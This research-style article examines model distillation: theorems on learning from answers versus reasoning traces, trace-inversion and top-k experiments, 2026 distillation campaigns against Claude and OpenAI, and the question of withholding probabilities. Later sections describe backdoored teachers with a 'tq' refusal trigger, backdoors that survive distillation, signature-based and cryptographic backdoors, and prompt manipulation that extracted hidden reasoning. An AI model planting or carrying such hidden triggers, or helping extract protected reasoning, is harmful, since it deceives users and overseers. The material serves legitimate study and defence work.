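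Small errors matter more when the steps are random. Suppose a model flips 101 coins that each land on 1 with probability 0.52, then outputs the majority. A copy that treats the coins as fair has a KL error of only 0.0008 on each flip. But the model outputs 1 with probability 0.66 and the copy does so with probability 0.5, so the copy's KL error on the answer is 0.05, about 60 times its error on each flip. So a learner that predicts single steps to accuracy ε may need far more data to predict answers to the same accuracy.

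There is also a general limit on how many more examples the learner needs when the reasoning is hidden. If n traces are enough for error ε/24, then a number of prompts with answers proportional to

(M/ε) × (1 + n)

is enough for error ε.

To prove this, Doron-Arad and colleagues fill in the missing reasoning in every possible way. For n prompts there are 2^(nM) possible sets of traces. The copier runs the trace learner on each set to get a list of candidate copies. One set is the true one, so the list very likely contains a good copy. The copier then uses further answers to combine the candidates. The number of answers it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and this logarithm is proportional to nM. In the parity example, 20 traces of 99 steps would mean running the learner 2^1980 times, so the proof limits the data needed but doesn't give a practical method.

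The extra factor of M/ε is sometimes necessary. Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with a hidden sign, plus or minus. Each prompt produces a trace of 100 intermediate bits, one for each sign, and each bit matches its sign with probability 0.75. The answer that follows matches the prompt's own sign with probability 0.58. About 30 traces, from any of the prompts, are enough to learn nearly all the signs, but a copier who sees only answers needs about 100 for each prompt, or 10,000 in total.

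The general limit compares learning from answers at error ε with learning from traces at the much smaller error ε/24. No general bound exists when both must reach the same accuracy, because Doron-Arad and colleagues can construct classes for which hiding the reasoning multiplies the resources needed to learn by any factor they like. But they have to tune each class to one accuracy, so we can infer little about natural models from these examples.

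### The logistic example

The most natural class in the paper consists of logistic rules, which put a weighted sum of the last d bits through the logistic function to get the probability of a 1. With M = d² steps, the number of examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

- d/ε with traces
- d²/ε with answers only

For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100,000 traces or 100 million answers, ignoring constants.

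Learning from answers alone takes more data because d weights can store about d² bits. After d² steps, the weights can independently set the answers to on the order of d² prompts, and the learner gets information about only one of them from each answer. The same argument applies to linear threshold rules and settles a question from 2025 by showing that traces reduce the data needed for that class from order d² to order d when T is at least d².

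The saving is in the number of prompts, not tokens, because each trace in this example is a million tokens long. But the original model has to generate those tokens whether or not the copier sees them, and the copier may have to pay for them either way.

Learning from traces is also computationally easy here. Each visible prefix fixes the inputs to the next step, so training is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem that standard methods solve. However, the guarantee for the paper's efficient method requires about d²/ε traces. Doron-Arad and colleagues leave open whether an efficient learner can succeed with d/ε.

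Doron-Arad and colleagues reduce noisy parity to learning these logistic rules from answers alone, so if noisy parity is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn them this way. The central step is to compute a parity with a rule that only takes weighted sums. Let m be the length of the string and S the number of ones in the secret positions. For k from 1 to m, the model writes 1 at step k if S is at least k, and 0 otherwise. If S is 3, it writes 1, 1, 1 and then zeros. At the last step, the rule adds up these tokens with alternating signs. The result is the parity of S, for example 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 when S is 3 and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 when S is 4.

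Very large weights make the first m steps almost deterministic. The last step uses smaller weights, so that with 10 percent noise the final bit is 1 with probability 0.9 when S is odd and 0.1 when S is even. The weights shift by one position at each step, so the prompt has to contain many carefully placed copies of the input. For a 99-bit parity, the prompt is 990,200 bits long.

### When traces come from several thinkers

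So far, a single rule has produced all the reasoning. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* shows that visible reasoning can stop making learning computationally easier when it comes from several sources, even if every trace is correct. These sources, which Joshi and colleagues call thinkers, agree on the answer to every prompt but reach it by different steps.

Suppose a secret key turns each prompt into a number, and the answer is yes or no depending on whether the number falls in a "yes" interval or a "no" interval. There are several of each. Alice checks that the number is outside each "no" interval. When the answer is yes, every check succeeds, so her trace is a row of ones. Bob checks whether the number is inside each "yes" interval. When the answer is no, every check fails, so his trace is a row of zeros.

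Suppose the training data contain Alice's reasoning whenever the answer is yes and Bob's whenever it is no. Every trace is valid, but the learner could have worked it out from the answer. Traces from either one alone would have made the problem easy. Joshi and colleagues use this construction to prove that learning linear threshold rules from two thinkers can be as hard as breaking a lattice-based encryption scheme, even if every trace is labeled with its author.

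A learner can still train one copy on Alice's traces and another on Bob's. For almost every new prompt, one of the copies will produce a correct trace, but the learner can't efficiently tell which.

Mixing the thinkers at random doesn't solve the problem if the traces don't show who wrote them. Suppose several versions of Bob test the same intervals in different orders. When the answer is yes, exactly one test succeeds, but its position in the trace is random and so carries no information. Sorting the traces by author would make learning easy again, because each author's traces would cover the whole range of prompts.

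The learner can also avoid the difficulty by choosing which questions to request reasoning for. Another algorithm in the paper requests reasoning traces in small batches, each from a single thinker, and trains one predictor on each batch. It concentrates on questions that earlier predictors got wrong, and it combines the predictors by a weighted vote. The number of traces per batch does not depend on the final accuracy, and the number of batches grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε).

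These worst-case constructions resemble a real problem with training data. For example, the MathInstruct dataset combines 13 collections, with some solutions written in ordinary language and others as computer programs. The theory gives a reason to keep such styles apart, or to rewrite them in a common format, even when all the solutions are correct.

### What providers show

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini usually hide their models' reasoning and return only the answer, sometimes with a short summary of the reasoning. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic leaves out the reasoning by default and provides a summary if the caller asks for one. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lists summaries as the only readable form of reasoning. Many open models, including DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models, show their reasoning in full.

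Anthropic says its latest restrictions on reasoning are meant to make distillation harder. It is concerned that a copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards against misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons development. It also uses classifiers to detect distillation and limits the transfer of reasoning from advanced models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) mentions another possible reason to hide reasoning, which is that it can reveal system prompts, safety policies or private information.

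### Gains without the original traces

In the same March 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues test whether hiding a model's reasoning stops a student model from benefiting from it. They use examples from an open model to train a helper model to write plausible reasoning for a given question and answer. The helper then writes reasoning for questions that a closed model has answered, and the student trains on the result. This method is called trace inversion, although the helper does not need to recover the closed model's original reasoning.

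The closed model was GPT-5.4 mini, and the students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The helper learned from either the strong open model DeepSeek-R1 or a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 (competition mathematics), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming), in that order.

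| Student's training data | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2 / 28.3 / 28.9 | 42.1 / 16.6 / 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 / 27.6 / 0.8 | 13.0 / 6.3 / 1.4 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 / 1.6 / 0.0 | 16.4 / 5.5 / 0.4 |
| The weak model's own reasoning | 63.2 / 19.7 / 22.9 | 48.8 / 11.3 / 9.1 |
| Reconstructed reasoning, weak helper | 73.2 / 31.6 / 25.6 | 48.3 / 16.8 / 10.2 |
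| R1's own reasoning | 72.2 / 43.7 / 33.2 | 59.6 / 23.8 / 9.8 |
| Reconstructed reasoning, R1 helper | 76.0 / 43.7 / 28.9 | 52.4 / 19.9 / 10.0 |

Training on reconstructed reasoning worked far better than training on the closed model's answers, with or without summaries. Some of the lowest scores probably reflect a change in output format more than a loss of ability, since Qwen could already solve 29 percent of the programming problems before this training.

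The benefit of access to the closed model is less clear. Compared with no extra training, using the weak helper raised Qwen's scores by only 2.0 points in mathematics and 3.3 on JEEBench, and lowered its programming score by 3.3. The R1 helper led to larger gains, but training on R1's own reasoning worked at least as well in four of the six comparisons and needed no access to GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, so their method should be most useful when the closed model is well ahead of every open one. The students also remained well behind GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 91.4, 85.1 and 66.9. More data helped in mathematics, where Qwen reached 80.8 percent on MATH500 with 15,000 queries.

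In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the teacher to compare reconstructed reasoning with its real traces. When the helper had also learned from R1, Qwen scored 74.1 percent on MATH500 after training on reconstructions made from questions and answers alone, and 72.2 percent after training on R1's real traces. They suggest that the reconstructions are cleaner, because real traces contain dead ends and backtracking.

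In a November follow-up, *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern using a single helper for many different teachers. A student with 1.5 billion parameters often did at least as well with reconstructed reasoning as with the real traces. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the teacher, reconstructed reasoning raised the student's scores by 8.9 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and 6.4 on MATH-500, compared with training on final responses alone. They caution that a more accurate student does not show that the helper recovered the teacher's original reasoning.

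### Why the theorems allow this

The hardness theorems concern a learner that must work out an unknown rule from the rule's answers. Qwen and Llama had learned a lot of mathematics and science before these experiments, so they did not need to learn algebra from GPT-5.4 mini's answers. A few thousand worked examples could help them use what they already knew.

The helper also has an easier task than the learner in the theorems. A mathematics problem usually has many valid solutions, and a model that is good at the subject can often write one when given the answer. The student can learn from any valid solution.

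In the parity problem, the valid steps depend on the secret set. Suppose the prompt is 101 and the correct answer is 1. The running parity could have been 1, 1, 1 if position 1 is secret and position 3 is not, or 0, 0, 1 if the reverse is true. A helper can write either trace, and both lead to the right answer. But the student will learn the right set only if the helper chooses steps that fit the same secret set in every example. To do that, the helper would have to solve noisy parity.

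## What copying from text and from probabilities achieves in practice

A copier who distils a language model (the teacher) usually starts with a capable open model (the student) and trains it further on the teacher's outputs. The student can succeed by scoring well on tasks, matching the teacher's probabilities, or inheriting behaviour that the teacher shows only in special circumstances. A student that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

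### The same teacher with and without its probabilities

*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) is a study of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. The teacher in the study refuses ordinary requests that contain the string "tq". The researchers trained pairs of students that differed only in whether they saw the teacher's probabilities.

All the students trained on the same 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained tq. There were three kinds of student:

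- Fully distilled students learned from the teacher's answers and its next-token probabilities.
- Text-only students learned from the same answers without the probabilities.
- No-teacher students learned from human-written answers to the ordinary prompts, and from the refusal on the 150 prompts with tq.

The main measure, selectivity, is a model's refusal rate after tq minus its refusal rate after one of six other two-letter strings. A model that refuses after any unusual string has a selectivity near 0.

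Sumit and colleagues trained text-only students in two settings where the teacher had made a difference. In the first, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher taught a 0.5-billion-parameter student, and tq was always at the end of the prompt. In the second, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 teacher taught a 1-billion-parameter student, and tq was at a random position. The table gives averages over three runs.

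| Model | Qwen: refusals on tq | Qwen: selectivity | Llama: refusals on tq | Llama: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 99.5% | 0.005 | 99.5% | 0.612 |
| Fully distilled | 95% | 0.513 | 47% | 0.190 |
| Text only | 62% | 0.398 | 27% | 0.108 |
| No teacher | 10% | 0.013 | 15% | 0.030 |

Copying from text alone closed 77 percent of the selectivity gap between the no-teacher and fully distilled students in the Qwen setting and 49 percent in the Llama setting.

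These percentages measure how much of the effect of distillation remains without probabilities, not how faithful the copy is. A perfect copy of the Qwen teacher would have a selectivity of 0.005, because that teacher refuses after 99 percent of the wrong strings too. The fully distilled student refuses after 44 percent of them and the text-only student after about 22 percent. Both students learned a narrower rule than the teacher's, though the fully distilled student came somewhat closer to it.

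The teacher's text may also have helped for a reason that has little to do with the backdoor. The text-only and no-teacher students were trained on the same refusals for the 150 prompts with tq, so the whole difference between them comes from the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student fits text from a model of its own family more easily than text written by people. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's answers and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human ones. The easier fit may have left the student more capacity for the few examples with tq. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation.

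In other settings, the teacher made little difference. When tq came at the end of the prompt, Llama students reached a selectivity of 0.886 without a teacher and 0.910 with full distillation. All these results come from small models, one trigger and one refusal, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

### Training on only the most likely tokens

Full probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more take up a lot of storage, so developers often keep only the k most likely tokens at each position. They rescale the probabilities of those tokens to sum to 1 and train the student to match them. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves that this training objective does not depend on how much probability the student gives to the other tokens.

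Suppose the teacher gives its four most likely tokens a total probability of 0.8, and a student gives them only 0.4 in the same proportions. The student's probabilities for these tokens match the teacher's exactly once each set is rescaled to sum to 1, so the objective does not penalize the error. But the student's KL divergence from the teacher is 0.335 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

When a student trains on ready-made text, it does only modestly worse with the teacher's top probabilities than with all of them. Khanbayov and Kurban distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per token on new text, so lower is better. The student reached 11.653 with all the teacher's probabilities and 12.150 with the top 256, which adds about 0.04 nats per token to the log loss.

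The choice of models mattered more than k, the number of top tokens used. With k at 64, a student with 0.6 billion parameters had an average KL divergence of 0.825 from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. Increasing k to 1,024 reduced this to 0.731, while keeping k at 64 and using a student with 1.7 billion parameters reduced it to 0.430.

Truncation did far more damage when the student trained on its own text, with the teacher supplying probabilities for each next token. Where the teacher's probabilities made the next token fairly predictable, the divergence was 0.45 with the top 100 tokens and 0.42 with all of them. Where many continuations were plausible, it was 4.03 with the top 100 and 0.59 with all of them. This training would be hard for an outside copier to do through a current chat interface, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for continuing an answer that the student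 has begun.

Khanbayov and Kurban did not include a student trained on text alone, so their results show the harm from losing some probabilities rather than all of them. Earlier findings on truncation are also mixed. Several studies found it harmless or helpful, while others found that it made students less well calibrated, or that it dropped tokens decisive for tool use even though it kept 99.99 percent of the probability.

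Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, a student trained on the top 1,024 tokens had slightly better perplexity (18.3) than one trained on all the probabilities (18.6). But perplexity measures how well the student predicts real text. When Khanbayov and Kurban instead measured agreement with the teacher, in three other settings, using more tokens always helped, up to 4,096, the most they tried.

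A copier who gets the top 20 log probabilities from a commercial interface can avoid part of the blind spot. Subtracting the sum of the 20 probabilities from 1 gives the total for all other tokens, so the copier can treat "any other token" as a twenty-first outcome and train the student to match that too. But the 20 values do not show how that total is divided among the other tokens. Someone who knew the teacher's last layer could work out the whole distribution from slightly more values than the model's width, or 4,097 for Qwen3-8B.

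### Campaigns reported in 2026

Competitors seem to find a teacher's text valuable even without probabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes three campaigns to copy abilities from Claude. The company attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They reached Claude through proxy services that resell access, because Anthropic does not sell access in China.

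These exchanges contained no log probabilities, since Anthropic does not return any. The copiers collected answers about coding, tool use and reasoning. In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write the reasoning that might have led there. This resembles the trace inversion that Zhang and colleagues tested, except that Claude was the helper. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A student can use such grades for reinforcement learning without imitating Claude's text.

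Reports later in the year described larger campaigns. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack on the company. By September it had named seven Chinese labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* attributes 151 million of the queries to Alibaba.

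Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory (2026). They named six firms and said these had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy and described access routes that included ordinary interfaces, cloud providers and shared premium subscriptions.

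OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, reports a campaign that targeted its models' hidden reasoning and began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models so that the models reproduced the reasoning. They did not break the encryption that protects it.

The companies themselves hold most of the evidence about who was responsible. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime and sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Anthropic also uses its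 February statement to argue for export controls on chips, so it has a political reason to stress the threat.

The reports also do not show how good the copies are. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify what distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole. The volume of traffic is mainly evidence that the copiers expected to gain something, since, if the figures are right, several labs independently judged it worth running thousands of accounts to collect text.

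### How much exact reasoning is worth

The July campaign suggests that some copiers want more than answers and summaries. When OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries, and the advantage remained after a little reinforcement learning. O’Shei (2026) reports this result in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, which describes OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

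Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a realistic copier would continue training after distillation by rewarding the student for good answers. With that step, data that anyone can easily get from current interfaces improved the student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did.

Both findings can be right, because OpenAI compared exact reasoning with summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues warn about any defence that leaks enough to reconstruct approximate reasoning. A bare summary may leak too little for that, and the tasks were also different. Both results also suggest that the student does not need to learn everything from the teacher. A rough imitation can be enough to start with if the student can then practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

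### Assumptions that fail for a typical copier

None of this contradicts the hardness theorems, because a typical copier does not face the problem they describe.

First, the theorems are about worst cases, or about models that the proofs construct with a random secret inside. An ordinary language model acquired its abilities through training, which is itself an efficient learning algorithm. If noisy parity is hard to learn, gradient descent on samples could not have put a large secret parity into the model, because it would first have had to find that parity in the data. Someone with the same data and computing power could therefore train another model to have the same abilities.

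This argument applies less to a copier who doesn't have the same data. The owner may have trained on private documents, on reasoning traces, or with rewards for correct answers, and a copier who sees only answers may lack whatever made the learning easy. The argument also doesn't establish how much computation the copier would need, since the original training run might have taken months on the world's largest computers.

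The student in the theorems also starts with no useful knowledge. Such knowledge can greatly reduce the number of samples in the statistical bound from the beginning. For a 1,000-bit key, the bound is about 7,000 samples if every key is considered equally likely, but about 140 if the student's earlier training gave the right candidate a weight of one in a million. A student that has read much of the internet has a similar advantage in learning algebra or programming, but not in learning a randomly chosen key, because nothing it has read depends on the key. The reductions therefore still apply to a student with any amount of earlier training, as long as the owner picks the key independently.

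Finally, the theorems require closeness over the whole distribution, but a copier usually wants something much weaker. The Qwen3 student, with an average divergence of 0.731 nats per token, is far from its teacher by that standard. If the average were the same on the teacher's own text, the divergence would reach 73 nats after 100 tokens, and anyone who could compute both models' probabilities could tell their outputs apart with near certainty. But a customer who wants working code would judge the student by whether its code runs.

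The theorems that guarantee success are just as far from practice. The guarantee of Golowich and colleagues requires far more logit queries than anyone could make, while the campaigns of 2026 involved millions of exchanges without logits. The copiers could use fewer and weaker queries because they wanted useful student models, and neither kind of theorem gives a bound for that goal.

### What a high-scoring copy can lack

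The theorems do apply to behaviour that depends on a secret, but a copy can also lack a behaviour simply because that behaviour is rare. Sumit and colleagues also trained students from backdoored teachers on prompts that never contained tq, and these students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every model family.

Ordinary tests would not reveal such a gap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Gemma students scored about the same whether or not their training prompts had included tq, so the score doesn't show whether a student has the backdoor.

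A copier who suspects the tq backdoor could easily find it by trying all 676 strings of two lowercase letters. A trigger of 128 random bits would make such a search infeasible. A pseudorandom function would be harder still to copy, because knowing its value at one input doesn't help the copier predict its value at another.

Safeguards may be another rare behaviour that copies lose. A copier who collects millions of answers about programming will see few refusals to help with a biological weapon. Both Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warn of this loss. It can be explained without the theorems, since a copier who wants the student to refuse can easily teach it to.

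But rare behaviour doesn't always disappear. Sumit and colleagues cite an attack by De Muri and colleagues that builds a trigger from tokens common in the training text, so that the backdoor passes to the student even if the full trigger never appears. They also cite Cloud and colleagues, who found that a teacher can pass on traits through unrelated text if it and the student started from the same base model. The buyer of a distilled model therefore can't assume that the teacher's hidden behaviours are gone.

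The behaviour a student inherits can also differ from its teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with tq at the end of the prompt also refused in 44 to 89 percent of cases when it appeared in the middle, but their students did so in only 10 to 14 percent. A test with tq only in the middle would make the students look almost free of the backdoor, although they still refused at least 85 percent of the time when it came at the end.

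### Planting hardness on purpose

An owner who wanted a model to be hard to copy could add a keyed behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to hide one. Its first construction uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. The altered classifier treats part of its input as a message with a signature and checks the signature with a public key. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever output the owner wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before.

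Someone who can only query the classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered and unaltered versions differ, because that would require forging a signature. Seeing a few working triggers doesn't help, since each signature is valid only for its own message. For certain simple networks with random weights, Goldwasser and colleagues can hide a backdoor even from people who have the weights, by drawing the weights from the pancake distributions of continuous LWE instead of the usual Gaussian. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues later built backdoors from cryptographic circuits inside transformers, in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024).

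A copier who distilled a model with a signature backdoor would get a student without the backdoor, but would lose nothing else. If the backdoor is undetectable through queries, no efficient copier that relies on queries will get a student that does noticeably worse on any efficient test than one distilled from the unaltered model. Otherwise, anyone could detect the backdoor by running the copier and testing the student.

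The owner could also change every answer openly, for example by having the model end each one with a signature on the text before it. No efficient copier could then come close to the original's distribution, because almost every string it produced would need a new valid signature. The total variation distance would be nearly 1. But the copier would delete the signatures and train on the answers. The resulting copy would fail the formal standard and still serve a buyer well, which is the reverse of what happened with the coin-flip copier.

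To protect the general ability, the owner would have to make the useful part of ordinary answers hard to learn from, but paying customers need that part too. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less effective for distillation without making them worse for legitimate users. No cryptographic proof supports such methods. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that seem effective right after distillation fail once the student is trained further with reinforcement learning.

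Planted behaviour could still help an owner prove theft of the weights, because the owner could demonstrate in court that the stolen file responds to a signed message. The behaviour would not help against distillation, because the distilled student never learns to check the signature. A mark has to be easy to learn to survive distillation, so the hard-to-learn behaviour that the hardness theorems provide is unsuitable.

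### The case for and against withholding probabilities

The best argument for withholding probabilities is that they give a copier a lot of information with few queries. One query can reveal a probability that would take millions of samples to estimate, and log probabilities helped Carlini and colleagues recover the last layers of commercial models. In theory, a logit oracle makes every model of low logit rank efficiently learnable. Passive samples are not enough if noisy parity is hard, and no one knows whether samples after chosen prefixes would be enough. Probabilities also helped in the backdoor study, where they raised the Qwen student's refusals on tq from 62 to 95 percent. Most customers only read the text, so the company can withhold probabilities without hurting them.

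The best argument against hiding probabilities is that copiers already get what they want from text. The campaigns to copy Claude collected millions of exchanges from a provider that returns no probabilities. Interfaces that do return them give at most 20 per position, and a better match between teacher and student can help more than having many times that number. Reinforcement learning can also make up for some of what imitation misses. Finally, hiding probabilities would not stop a copier from using Claude as a grader.

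Withholding next-token probabilities also makes models harder to check. Without them, Price and colleagues' method for comparing two models needs far more queries. Customers lose an easy source of evidence about whether a provider is really running the model it advertises and how confident a model is in an answer.

On balance, withholding probabilities is a reasonable defence against someone who wants the last layer or a close statistical match, but it does little to protect the model's abilities. The amount of text a copier can collect probably matters more for copying those abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum lists the number of outputs among the factors that determine how capable the student becomes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI has concentrated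 on protecting hidden reasoning. By its own measurements, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cutting the number of exchanges by 99 percent may still leave a useful amount. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February, and such a cut would leave 160,000, about as many as the company attributed to DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues improved a small student model at competition mathematics with less than a tenth of that number.
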